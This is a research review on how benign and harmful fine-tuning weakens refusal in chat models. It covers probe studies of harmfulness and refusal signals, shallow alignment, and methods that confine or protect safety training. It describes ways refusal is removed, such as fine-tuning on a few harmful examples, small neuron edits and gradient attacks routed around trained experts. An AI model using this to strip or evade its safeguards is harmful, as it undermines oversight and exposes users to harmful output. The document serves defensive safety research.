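Refusal is easy to damage, and how it fails gives another way to test the reuse hypothesis, this time without pretraining a new model. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that ten harmful training examples were enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with nearly any harmful request. Ordinary, harmless instruction data also weakened refusal, though less. The damage can build up over several rounds of training. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained two chat models on code, German summaries and science questions in turn, using all six possible orders. Harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests a model answers, rose in every case, on average from 52% to 69% in Mistral-7B and from 6% to 34% in Llama-3-8B.

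Qi and colleagues suggested that the model might forget its safety training, or that training it to be helpful might conflict with refusing. According to the reuse hypothesis, pretraining builds the representation of harmfulness and safety fine-tuning only links it to refusal. If so, the representation should survive further fine-tuning while the link weakens. If the model instead forgets what it learned about harm, its activations for harmful and harmless requests should become harder to tell apart. The refusal rate falls in both cases, so measuring it can't show which one occurred.

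### Harm and refusal at different tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that a chat model's activations reflected whether a request was harmful at one token position and whether the model would refuse it at a later one. The first position is the last token of the user's request. The second is the last of the fixed chat template tokens that follow the request and mark the start of the model's turn. When the model accepted a harmful request, its activations at the first position were like those for harmful requests it refused, but at the second they were more like those for harmless requests it accepted. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

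To test the directions causally, Zhao and colleagues asked models whether a request could cause harm and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than trigger refusals, since "Certainly" is the opposite of a refusal. The second result is weaker evidence, because a direction that only promoted words of refusal would also produce "No".

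They also fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests and found that this had "minimal impact" on the harmfulness signal. The reuse hypothesis predicts this result, but it remains open whether benign fine-tuning, meaning further training on ordinary data, would also have little impact on the signal.

### 138 fine-tuned models

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues tested this in November 2026 on eight chat models from five families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on five ordinary datasets: three of varied instructions with answers (Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca), one of maths problems (GSM8K) and one of medical exam questions (MedQA). Three LoRA runs for each combination of model and dataset produced 120 fine-tuned models. Full fine-tuning of two of the models on the three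 instruction datasets produced another 18.

Refusal weakened in 84 of the 138 runs, where weakening means that harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points. The instruction datasets caused nearly all of these cases. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused to explain how to rob a bank when asked before fine-tuning. It still refused after training on GSM8K, but began to set out a plan after training on Alpaca. The only maths or medical run that weakened refusal was OLMo-2-13B trained on GSM8K.

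Before fine-tuning, the team trained linear probes to separate harmful from harmless requests at each layer, both at the request's last token and at the template's last token. They then froze the probes and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned models. They measured how far apart the two kinds of request were by

d′ = (mean score on harmful requests − mean score on harmless requests) / standard deviation within the groups

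Retention is d′ after fine-tuning divided by d′ before, where d′ is the gap between the two means divided by the standard deviation. Suppose the means are 10 and 0 and the standard deviation is 2, so d′ is 5. If the gap shrinks to 5.3 and the standard deviation grows to 2.6, d′ falls to about 2.04 and retention is 0.41. The team typically found changes like these just before the answer in models whose refusal had weakened.

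| Model | Harmful compliance before | After, where refusal weakened | Retention just before the answer, refusal held | Retention just before the answer, refusal weakened | Retention at the request, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1% | 34–59% | 0.89–1.02 | 0.27–0.34 | 1.00–1.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3% | 23–34% | 0.62–0.89 | 0.44–0.53 | 1.01–1.03 |
| Ministral-8B | 24% | 46–92% | 0.69–0.96 | 0.44–0.49 | 1.00–1.07 |
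| Gemma-3-12B | 7% | 18–24% | 0.42–0.94 | 0.33–0.37 | 1.03–1.13 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1% | 12–48% | 0.46–0.93 | 0.20–0.45 | 0.97–1.04 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1% | 13–36% | 0.51–0.85 | 0.35–0.49 | 0.97–1.01 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2% | 13–22% | 0.88–0.99 | 0.57–0.76 | 1.00–1.02 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (MoE) | 1% | 11–22% | 0.78–0.91 | 0.41–0.50 | 1.00–1.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full fine-tuning | 1% | 54–84% | none | 0.23–0.26 | 0.98–1.05 |
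| Qwen3-8B, full fine-tuning | 3% | 41–71% | none | 0.32–0.41 | 1.02–1.07 |

Retention at the request stayed between 0.97 and 1.13 in every model, including one that answered 92% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, median retention was 0.38 in models where refusal had weakened and 0.87 in models where it had held. Across all 138 models, retention just before the answer had a rank correlation of −0.87 with the rise in harmful compliance, compared with only 0.16 for retention at the request.

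Just before the answer, the weakened models' representations of harmful requests had moved towards those of harmless requests, which stayed where they were. On a scale where the original model's harmless requests average 0 and its harmful ones average 1, the harmful requests that the weakened models answered had a median position of 0.39, compared with 0.62 for those they still refused. At the request's last token, the answered ones were still at 0.95.

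Refusal weakened less in the MoE model than in most of the others. But the dense Qwen3-32B was about equally robust, so the MoE model's size or earlier training could explain its robustness just as well as its architecture could. The LoRA runs changed only attention weights, so they don't show what happens when the router or experts are trained further. Full fine-tuning weakened refusal more than LoRA did on the same datasets, although the learning rates also differed.

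MLP outputs lost more separation just before the answer than the outputs of other sublayers did. The LoRA runs had not changed any MLP weights, so the MLPs' loss must have come from changes in their input.

### Why freeze the probe?

A frozen probe is a better guide than a new one to what the unchanged parts of a fine-tuned network can still detect. Suppose fine-tuning moves the harm signal from the first coordinate of the activations to the second. A new probe will find it there, but a frozen probe will fail, as will any component that still reads the first coordinate. If Cao and colleagues had trained a new probe on each fine-tuned model, its success would have shown only that some difference between harmful and harmless requests remained.

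Where refusal had weakened, median retention just before the answer was 0.67 with newly trained probes and 0.38 with frozen ones. So nearly half of the loss measured with frozen probes comes from the signal changing form, and a new linear probe can't recover the rest.

We should expect some change at this token in any fine-tuned model, because the network computes the first token of its answer there. As a control, the team froze a probe for whether a request was long or short, which is unrelated to harm. Its retention was 0.58 where refusal had weakened and 0.72 where refusal had held. General disruption therefore explains part of the drop, but harmfulness followed refusal much more closely than request length did.

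The signal at the request is also less intact than it appears from the main figures. The harmful and harmless requests came largely from different collections, which makes them easier to separate. On requests from collections not used to train the probes, retention at the request was 0.84 where refusal had weakened and 0.94 where it had held. Just before the answer, retention was still much lower where refusal had weakened, at 0.46, compared with 0.89 where it had held. But when safe and unsafe prompts were written to resemble each other, retention just before the answer fell only to 0.80 even where refusal had weakened, so the two positions differ much less for such prompts.

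### Readable does not mean used

A probe can detect a signal that the network doesn't use. In the toy network, for example, a probe could detect the harm signal even before fine-tuning, when the model never refused. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either token position.

In LoRA runs that ended with weakened refusal, median retention just before the answer had fallen to 0.50 after an eighth of the training, close to its final 0.45, while harmful compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. The loss of signal could therefore be causing the loss of refusal. But the same timing could occur if the probe reads only a by-product of the signal that controls refusal. If a model refuses whenever that signal exceeds a threshold, the signal and its by-product can both fall a long way before behaviour changes.

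In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide some causal evidence from models fine-tuned on harmful data. They copied the original model's activations at one layer into the damaged model while it processed the request and as it wrote each token of the answer. Refusal returned once the chosen layer was deep enough, about halfway through the network in Llama-3.1-8B. The later layers could therefore still produce refusals when they received the right input. Freezing the earlier layers may not protect refusal, however, because a repair that works at one depth doesn't show that damage can occur only below it. The copied activations also contain everything the original model had computed up to that layer, so the experiment can't identify what was missing. Restoring only the harm signal at the template's last token would be a more specific test.

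How well the refusal direction is preserved doesn't reliably indicate how much safety remains either. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tried two ways of protecting safety during sequential fine-tuning. The first mixed in examples of refusals and of normal answers to harmless requests. The second trained the model to reproduce its original outputs on the same examples. In Mistral, the first method lowered harmful compliance to 1%, although the refusal direction rotated to a cosine similarity of 0.72 with the original. The second kept the direction almost unchanged, with a similarity of 0.98, but left harmful compliance at 47%. That is close to the original Mistral's 52%, as expected from a method that aimed to preserve the model's behaviour.

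Their result for Llama-3-8B is harder to reconcile with simple reuse. Removing the model's own refusal direction eliminated only 6% of its refusals after training with examples of refusals, compared with 71% after training on the original outputs. Refusal training can apparently make refusal depend on something other than the single direction it depended on before.

### Is safety lost or masked?

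Later training could also leave the link to refusal in place but strengthen something that competes with it. Suppose a model refuses when the push towards refusal exceeds the push towards answering by more than 2, and the two pushes start at 3 and 0. The model would stop refusing if the push towards refusal fell to 1, or if the push towards answering rose to 2. Removing the push towards answering would restore refusal only in the second case.

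In *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) took two reasoning models and removed neurons that mattered for reasoning but not for safe answers. Both models became clearly safer, whereas removing a random 20% of neurons made no difference. The team concluded that reasoning training masks safety mechanisms without erasing them. *R1-Act* (2025) similarly reports that explicitly prompting reasoning models to apply what they have learned about safety substantially reduces unsafe behaviour.

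Two limitations weaken the evidence from the neuron experiment. Li and colleagues chose how many neurons to remove by measuring safety on one of the two benchmarks they reported, so the procedure partly selected for success. They also note that these two models were not built from safety-trained ones. Whatever the removal uncovered may therefore have come from pretraining or the reasoning examples rather than from earlier safety training.

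Their repair method suggests that something useful remained. They trained small adapters to make each original model's activations on harmful prompts resemble those of the version with neurons removed. Harmful answers on one benchmark fell from 33% to 0% in one model and from 45% to 1% in the other, while accuracy on two maths tests fell by only one or two points. But the adapters could have learned something new rather than reactivated an old mechanism.

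Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, fine-tuned the chat models Qwen2.5-3B and 7B on 10,000 reasoning examples with no harmful content. Compliance with harmful requests rose from 10% to 20% in the 3B model and from 13% to 25% in the 7B model. The researchers trained one probe to detect whether a request was harmful and another to predict whether the model would refuse it. After fine-tuning, the harmfulness probe was still 98% accurate, but the refusal probe did no better at any layer than always guessing the more common outcome.

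Zhu and colleagues describe this loss of safety as a failure of decision, not of perception. But only their probe failed completely, and the models still didn't fulfil about 75% to 80% of harmful requests. Cao and colleagues, by contrast, could often tell from the activations just before the answer which harmful requests a weakened model would answer. In Zhu and colleagues' models, as in Nguyen and colleagues' reasoning-trained ones, whether the model complies may not be determined until it has written some of its reasoning. Zhu and colleagues found no comparable loss of safety alongside preserved reasoning in Qwen2.5-14B or in small Gemma and Ministral models.

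The two studies roughly agree on depth. In Zhu and colleagues' models, the changes specific to harmful prompts were concentrated at about 50% to 75% of the network's depth. In Cao and colleagues' models, the runs that weakened refusal began to differ from the other runs at 30% to 69% of the depth.

### Does safety training change only the first few words?

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, offer an explanation that may look like a rival. They gave safety-trained models and their base versions the same harmful answers and compared each pair's predictions at every token. The predictions differed most at the first few tokens and much less later on, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment.

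A base model will often refuse a harmful request if its answer already begins with a refusal. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests, but to only 2.1% when given "I apologize, but I cannot" as the start of its answer. Suppose a base model begins with a refusal 5% of the time, and completes 98% of the refusals it begins. If safety training makes it begin with a refusal 96% of the time, its overall refusal rate rises from about 5% to 94%, with no change in how it continues. On this account, safety training relies on an ability to continue refusals that the model already learned in pretraining.

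This also helps explain why refusal is fragile. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmful examples produced by far the largest gradients at the first few answer tokens, because the safety-trained model gave compliant openings a very low probability. A handful of training steps removed most refusals.

But the position of a change in the answer doesn't show where in the network the change arose. Any component could be responsible for the change in the first token, and some part of the network must still distinguish requests that should be refused from those that shouldn't. Shallow alignment is therefore compatible with the separation that Cao and colleagues found. Their second probe reads the token at which the model computes the first word of its answer.

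Changing how a model begins its answers is evidently not enough to weaken refusal. Every fine-tuning run in Cao and colleagues' study trained the model to begin its answers in a certain way, and the activations just before the answer moved considerably even in runs where refusal held. Something about the instruction datasets also mattered, but the study doesn't identify it.

Training also affects how shallow the change is. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) introduced safety training in stages and found that this suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as standard DPO. The difference persisted well into the answer. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. The model also seems to have the information it needs to refuse partway through an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the template tokens that normally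 open the model's turn into the middle of harmful answers. It found that harm was easy to detect from the activations at those tokens, and easier in longer answers. Standard safety training may not teach the model to act on that signal once it has started answering.

### Is the surviving signal older than safety training?

The harm signal that remains after benign fine-tuning may not come from pretraining. Cao and colleagues trained their probes on finished chat models, so instruction tuning or safety training could have created or reshaped what the probes detect.

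Lee and colleagues trained probes on three base models to separate harmful from harmless requests. These probes did almost as well as probes on the safety-trained versions, with AUROC scores of 0.91 to 0.94 compared with 0.95 to 0.98. The researchers conclude that the separation surviving further fine-tuning is a property of the pretrained representation. However, a classifier that used only the words in each request, without any language model, scored 0.83 to 0.85, so much of the separation could come from vocabulary. Two models can also separate the same requests along different directions, so later training may have replaced the original signal with a new one.

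An exploratory forum post by Maruyama and Pace, *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, gives further reason for caution. They followed Olmo 3 7B through training and found that harmful requests were already easy to separate from harmless ones, with a score of about 0.9, when the model had learned almost nothing. Rewording the test requests lowered the score to between 0.6 and 0.8. Steering the finished chat model with directions from late in pretraining had only a modest effect, while directions from any later training stage worked much better.

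A signal that survives fine-tuning was not necessarily learned before safety training. In Cao and colleagues' control, the signal for whether a request was long or short also kept 99% of its separation at the request. Short benign fine-tuning may leave most information about the request intact, regardless of when the model learned to represent it. A better test would train a harmfulness probe on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, freeze it, and apply it to both the chat model and its fine-tuned versions, using harmful and harmless requests with matched vocabulary. If the probe worked equally well in all of these models, the signal would predate safety training. Showing that refusal depends on the signal would still require an intervention.

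## Can safety training be confined to components found beforehand?

Training can be such an intervention. If refusal depends on a known set of components, a developer should be able to strengthen it by training only those. Several teams have tried this in much the same way. They look for components that seem to matter for refusal, freeze the rest of the model and train the chosen ones on refusals. They then measure how often harmful requests succeed, how often the model refuses harmless ones, and how much general ability it loses.

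A small update in a known place also takes less compute to train and is easier to inspect, which would be useful even if the reuse hypothesis were false. But the procedure controls only where the weights change, and a confined update can still act through frozen components, as in the toy network.

### Training one refusal circuit

In *SafeEvo*, Yu and colleagues confined training to the refusal circuits that they had found with learned masks. Their method, Safety Circuit Alignment, puts LoRA adapters on the MLP matrices and multiplies each update by a mask M:

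new weight = W + MBA

M is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron in the circuit and a 0 for every other neuron. If an ordinary adapter would change three neurons' outputs by (0.4, −0.3, 0.2), and only the second neuron is in the circuit, the masked adapter changes them by (0, −0.3, 0). All attention weights stay frozen.

The team compared this with ordinary LoRA training, which could change every MLP and attention matrix, and with training the same number of randomly chosen MLP neurons. The table shows averages over the three models. Attack success is also averaged over two sets of harmful requests, and the harmless requests resemble harmful ones.

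| Training | What it could change | Attack success | Harmless requests refused | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 35.7% | 2.3% | 55.6% |
| SFT | All matrices | 5.2% | 18.3% | 52.3% |
| SFT | Random neurons | 10.0% | 4.5% | 54.7% |
| SFT | Refusal circuit | 2.9% | 4.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO | All matrices | 8.6% | 14.1% | 57.0% |
| DPO | Random neurons | 13.1% | 4.5% | 55.0% |
| DPO | Refusal circuit | 2.2% | 8.8% | 54.7% |

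Training only the circuit lowered attack success by an average of 2.29 points more than ordinary SFT and 6.47 points more than ordinary DPO. The advantage over SFT comes entirely from Llama, where attack success was 3.6% with circuit training and 14.7% with ordinary SFT. The Llama circuit run also used batches four times as large as the standard SFT setting, which may explain some of its advantage. Circuit training did worse than ordinary SFT in Qwen (3.7% against 0.3%) and slightly worse in Mistral (1.6% against 0.6%). Under DPO, circuit training did better than ordinary training in Llama and Mistral and equally well in Qwen.

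### Does the circuit matter, or only the size of the update?

After SFT, training only the random neurons did about as well as training only the circuit on needless refusal and maths. After DPO, it caused fewer needless refusals. The milder side effects of confined training therefore seem to come from making a smaller update, regardless of which neurons it changes.

For harm, the choice of neurons did matter. Over four training runs per model, attack success on HarmBench in Llama averaged 5.5% when training was confined to the circuit and 20.3% when it was confined to random neurons. The averages were 11.3% and 19.8% in Qwen, and 5.4% and 12.6% in Mistral. In Llama, even the worst circuit run (8.8%) had lower attack success than the best of 18 runs with random neurons (11.3%). This comparison is much stronger evidence than the one with ordinary training, because its two conditions differ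 only in which neurons the training could change.

The mask search may have created a route to refusal instead of finding one, so it doesn't follow that pretraining had specialised these neurons for refusal. A random selection will also include many neurons that are barely active on the training prompts and so, by the gradient argument, learn slowly. A fairer control would be to train equally active neurons from outside the circuit.

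The low rate of needless refusal comes with less refusal of harmful requests. Yu and colleagues tested 200 harmful requests worded to look like the harmless ones. After circuit SFT, 62.0% of these succeeded in Llama, 47.5% in Qwen and 51.0% in Mistral, compared with 50.5%, 30.5% and 40.0% after ordinary SFT. Some of the improvement on harmless requests may therefore come from the models refusing less readily in ambiguous cases rather than distinguishing those cases better.

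### Training selected experts

Developers of MoE models also have to decide how to handle the router. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* argues that ordinary safety training allows a shortcut in which the router learns to send harmful requests to experts that already refuse them, leaving other experts unsafe.

To prevent this, the researchers started with instruction-tuned models and collected pairs of requests in which the model refused a plain harmful request but answered a disguised version of it. They scored each expert by how much more often the disguised versions activated it. They then alternated between training the highest-scoring experts to refuse, with the router frozen, and training the router to treat the disguised version like the plain one, with the experts frozen. The method therefore targets experts involved in failing to refuse, which are not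 necessarily experts that pretraining specialised for harmful content.

When the training data included three kinds of disguise, OLMoE's share of harmless answers rose from between 10% and 47%, depending on the kind, to at least 98% for all three. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, it rose from less than 10% to 100%. Needless refusals also rose, from 17% to 24% in OLMoE and from 5% to 24% in Qwen. Full fine-tuning raised Qwen's rate of needless refusal to between 50% and 97%.

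The researchers tested for the shortcut by making trained OLMoE models use the original model's routing while reading each prompt. In fully fine-tuned models, this lowered the share of harmless answers from almost 100% to between 54% and 61%. Ordinary safety training can evidently come to rely on changed routing, but it must also have changed the experts, since the original model gave harmless answers only 10% to 47% of the time. Models trained with the selective method lost only 4 to 6 percentage points in the same test, but their routing had hardly changed during training, so restoring the original routing was a much smaller intervention.

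Another experiment tested whether the selected experts were responsible for the improvement. Resetting their weights to the original values lowered the share of harmless answers from 100% to 31%, while resetting an equal number of random experts left it at 92%. This control is weaker than it looks because only the selected experts had been trained, so most of the random ones presumably had little or nothing to reset. The result shows that the trained experts contain the change, but other experts might have learned it equally well if they had been trained instead.

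The best check on the selection is to train random experts from the start. The researchers report that this reduced general ability and increased needless refusal. In OLMoE, however, 86% to 96% of the selections came from the first four layers, which contain 256 experts, and 128 experts were selected per batch. Choosing the right layers may therefore have mattered more than choosing particular experts within them. Training random experts from those four layers would test this.

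### Training selected neurons

In *NeST*, Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) chose individual MLP neurons to train in instruction-tuned models. They trained a linear probe in each layer to separate harmful from harmless prompts and kept the neurons with unusually large positive weights in the probe. They then grouped neurons that responded to similar prompts and trained one vector per group, which is added to the input weights of every neuron in that group. Neurons in the same group tended to receive similar gradients, so sharing an update loses little.

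Training only the selected neurons lowered the average success rate of 1,000 disguised harmful requests from 44.5% to 1.1% across ten text models, even though the harmful requests in the training data were all undisguised. Full fine-tuning lowered it to 1.0%, but trained an average of 7.6 billion parameters, compared with 0.4 million for the selected neurons. Rank-1 LoRA reached 7.6% with 4.1 million. With a different automatic judge, the selected neurons and LoRA were nearly tied, at 3.9% and 4.4%.

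Accuracy fell by 0.9 points on maths, 4.9 on science questions and 3.7 on general knowledge. The models refused only 0.9% of 500 harmless prompts, but these were reasoning questions from the same collection as the harmless training examples. The result therefore gives little evidence of how the models handle harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Yu and colleagues found most of the needless refusals among such requests.

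These comparisons don't isolate the effect of location, because LoRA differs from the selective method in both the form of its update and the neurons it can change. Isolating it would require grouping and training random neurons in the same way. Attack success rose as the selection threshold became stricter, from 0.5% with the loosest threshold to 1.1% with the standard one and 3.7% with the strictest. Including neurons with a weaker link to harmfulness therefore helped, which hints that there is no sharp boundary around a small set of safety neurons.

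### Starting an adapter from interpretable features

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a layer's activation as a weighted sum of many possible directions, called features:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

For any one input, most of the weights a are zero. Many features appear to correspond to recognisable concepts, such as moral judgment or data privacy. In *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) found the features whose weights differed most between safe and unsafe answers. They used the main directions among those features as the starting values of B, the LoRA matrix that sets the adapter's output directions. Training could then change B, so the method doesn't confine the update to those directions.

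On Gemma-2-2B, the share of safe answers rose from 52.8% to 96.8%, compared with 87.6% for ordinary LoRA and 89.2% for full fine-tuning. Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B both reached more than 99%, about 7 points above ordinary LoRA. Adding a penalty meant to keep activations within the feature subspace during training lowered Gemma-2-2B's result to 95.2%, so stricter confinement did not help.

Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for using features. The difference between average activations on safe and unsafe examples is a single vector, so if safety involves r directions, it always misses r − 1 of them. Separate features can recover them all, but the proof assumes that the autoencoder's directions closely match the model's real concepts. The proof also compares features with an average difference, not with LoRA, which can learn several directions at once. Starting LoRA's B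 matrix from random directions of the same size would be a more relevant comparison.

The team also varied the layers that it trained in Gemma-2-2B.

| Layers trained | Safe answers |
|---|---|
| 5 | 95.4% |
| 15 | 95.4% |
| 20 | 96.2% |
| 5, 10, 15 and 20 | 96.8% |
| All 26 | 92.4% |

The features hardly separated safe from unsafe examples in the first seven layers and separated them almost completely around layer 20. Yet training layer 5 worked nearly as well as training layer 20. All the rates are multiples of 0.2%, which would fit a test of 500 prompts. With that many prompts, the differences among the first four rows could easily be chance, but the drop from training all 26 layers is too large to be. Training fewer layers helped here, but it mattered little which ones, much as Hase and colleagues found when they edited facts.

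### Freezing safety units during later training

A developer can instead freeze a located component and train everything else, to protect existing refusals during later fine-tuning. In *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, Li and Kim (2024) propose that safety training mainly teaches a model to choose between fulfilling and refusing a request. They argue that such a simple decision should need few components.

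Li and Kim scored each neuron or attention channel by how much its activation varied on safety data and on ordinary data, scaled by the size of its output weights. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, they classified 1.3% of these units as important only for safety. Most units mattered for both safety and general ability, which fits Ponkshe and colleagues' failure to find a subspace used only for safety. Li and Kim then fine-tuned the model on ordinary instructions with different units frozen. The table shows the share of harmful requests that received the worst possible harm score.

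| Model and training data | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Safety units and 6% of shared units frozen | Safety units and all shared units frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% | 7.2% | 4.5% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Dolly | 0.3% | 18.8% | 10.6% | 9.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Alpaca | 3.0% | 23.0% | 19.4% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Dolly | 3.0% | 37.2% | 28.2% | 23.6% |

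Freezing helped in every case without reducing general ability, but in Llama 3 most of the damage remained. Wei and colleagues had found that freezing individual weights barely helped after 100 examples. Li and Kim froze whole units, including shared ones, which may leave fewer ways to bypass the old mechanism.

The strongest protection came from freezing about 72% of the units in Llama 2, so much of it could come from leaving less of the network to train. Li and Kim tested this by freezing 28.1% of the parameters in two arrangements, either nine consecutive "safety layers" or units they selected. After training on Alpaca, 18.4% of answers to harmful requests were unsafe with nothing frozen, 12.1% with the safety layers frozen and 8.2% with the selected units frozen. After training on maths, the figures were 17.9%, 11.8% and 10.3%, so selecting units was better than freezing the layers by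 only 1.5 points. Both arrangements targeted safety, so it is still unclear how much protection freezing the same number of random units would give.

Freezing weights may also be the wrong way to preserve what they do. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared protecting particular parts of the weights with protecting what the weights do on harmful prompts. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on maths problems mixed with 10% harmful examples. In one condition, the adapters started from the parts of each weight matrix that contributed least on harmful prompts, while the other parts stayed frozen. In another, the researchers multiplied each update by a projection that removes the directions found in activations on a sample of harmful prompts. If those activations always lie along the first coordinate, an update of (3, 2) becomes (0, 2), which has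 no effect on the sampled harmful prompts but can still change the response to other inputs.

After ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, the model gave unsafe answers to 56.0% of harmful requests. Starting the adapters from the supposedly safety-irrelevant parts lowered this only to 52.0%, whereas the projection lowered it to 5.2%. Using both lowered it to 3.6%, with slightly better maths performance than ordinary LoRA. Choosing where the adapters start is a weak form of confinement, because they can move away from those directions during training. Even so, a developer who wants to preserve refusals seems better off keeping the model's response to harmful prompts fixed than keeping selected weights fixed. The projection needs enough harmful prompts to work well. With 120 sampled prompts, 24.8% of answers were still unsafe, compared with about 4% to 6% with more than 220.

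### Is concentrated safety easier to damage?

The main objection to confined training is that it may give an attacker a smaller target. Very small edits to a model have removed most of its refusals. If a developer puts a value in a few components, someone who finds those components could disable the value without much effect on the model's other abilities.

Behrouzi and colleagues reply that their method is for models that a company hosts, where attackers can send prompts but can't change weights. They add that someone with full access to the weights can undo any kind of safety training. That is a reasonable defence for hosted models. But for models with downloadable weights, the amount of work an attack takes matters, and concentrating safety training in selected components could reduce it.

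Concentrating safety training in selected components has not so far proved to be a weakness against prompt attacks. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* tested OLMoE with an attack designed using knowledge of which experts the method had trained. The attack used the model's gradients to find text that would elicit a harmful answer and steer the request away from those experts. It succeeded 85% of the time on the original model, 60% after full fine-tuning and 12% after selective training. This is a demanding test of the routing, but it involved one type of attack on one small model. Attacks that adapted over several turns of conversation succeeded about half the time, even after the researchers extended the method to conversations.

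Ordinary safety training can also leave refusal dependent on a few components, since the small edits worked on models that had been through it. Researchers could use Yu and colleagues' models to test whether confined training makes refusal easier to remove. They could take the versions trained on all matrices, on random neurons and on the circuit, and count how many neurons they must switch off, or how many harmful examples they must train on, before each version stops refusing. They would have to search each version separately for the neurons whose removal most weakens refusal, because a confined update may depend on frozen components outside the circuit.

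Knowing the location of these components can also make safety easier to repair. Behrouzi and colleagues took ten models that other developers had fine-tuned for purposes such as medicine, finance and programming. Disguised harmful requests succeeded 53.8% of the time on average. The team retrained only the neurons it had already identified in the models these developers started from, and the rate fell to 0.8%. The old locations were evidently still usable after much further training, although the repair required new safety training, not just restoring old weights.

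A developer worried about refusal being concentrated in a few neurons could instead freeze the known safety neurons *during* safety training. The model would then have to learn to refuse through other neurons, and switching off the original set should no longer be enough to remove refusal. However, refusal spread over more of the network would probably be harder to correct with a small edit, as in the trade-off Nguyen and colleagues reported.

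One of Li and Kim's experiments gives some reason to think that safety training could use other neurons. They identified the 20% of units in the original Llama-7B that seemed least important and trained only those on general instructions, for twice as many epochs as full fine-tuning. The resulting model scored 3.5 out of 10 for helpfulness on the first turn of a conversation, compared with 2.8 after full fine-tuning. It was also better at maths (13.4% against 8.8%) but worse on general knowledge (33.7% against 37.8%). The training data did not teach refusal, but if refusal training worked equally well in such units, safety fine-tuning would not need components that pretraining had specialised for related content, even if it normally used them.

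## Can developers reserve a place before or during pretraining?

Li and Kim's experiment suggests that later training can work well even in parts of a network that seemed unimportant beforehand. A developer might therefore choose early where a value will be stored, by setting aside some parameters and steering the relevant learning into them. Several teams have done this with knowledge of subjects such as virology or Spanish. No one seems to have done it with a value in a large model, and the existing methods would need substantial changes first.

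### Gradient routing

In gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, the developer labels some of the training data, chooses which parameters each label may update, and blocks the gradient elsewhere. In ordinary backpropagation, the gradient at a point v in the network is a sum over all the points u that v feeds into. Gradient routing multiplies each term by a number α that depends on the training example:

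∂L/∂v = Σ α · ∂L/∂u · ∂u/∂v, summed over every u that v feeds into

If every α is 1, training proceeds as usual. An α of 0 stops the gradient along that connection. The forward pass stays the same, so the whole network still contributes to the prediction. If two neurons respond to a sentence about viruses and the sentence's label blocks the gradient to the second, both neurons help to predict the next word, but only the weights leading into the first neuron change.

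The California experiment used this method to tie one word to one entry of the residual stream. To remove knowledge of an unwanted topic, Cloud and colleagues routed the topic to chosen neurons and deleted those neurons after training. In a 0.7-billion-parameter model, they routed 20 words and word fragments related to virology, such as "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers.

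Deleting the neurons raised the loss sharply on ordinary text as well as on biology, so the separation was far from complete. The team repaired the model with a little training on ordinary text, then tried to restore its knowledge of biology by training it on two documents. The loss was still 0.182 above its original level on biology text, compared with 0.032 on ordinary text. Leaving the 20 routed words out of the measurement reduced the biology figure only to 0.171, so the neurons had learned more than those words.

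### Absorption

The virology result depends on an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Labelled examples first create useful features in the reserved parameters. Those features then help predict related unlabelled text. This reduces the error on that text, which leaves a weaker training signal for the rest of the network to learn it.

The gradient formula from earlier in the report shows how this could work. Suppose the correct output on a virology text is 1. A reserved neuron is active at 2, and labelled examples have raised its output weight to 0.4, so it contributes 0.8. A shared neuron is active at 0.5 and contributes nothing yet. The remaining error is 0.2, so the gradients are of size 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 for the reserved weight and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for the shared one. If the reserved neuron had contributed nothing, the error would have been 1 and the shared weight's gradient 0.5.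 The earlier specialisation therefore cuts the shared weight's gradient by four fifths, even though no mask applies to this text.

Absorption is direct evidence that learning follows existing specialisation, because the researchers choose where the specialisation begins and then let the unlabelled text update the whole model. Cloud and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove what it learned from stories that mentioned forests or trees. When they labelled only some of these stories, routing removed more than filtering out the labelled stories did, although it made the model worse at other stories. The effect did not appear in DEMix, a design in which only one module per layer runs at a time. This fits the explanation, since a module can't reduce the error on a text it doesn't run on.

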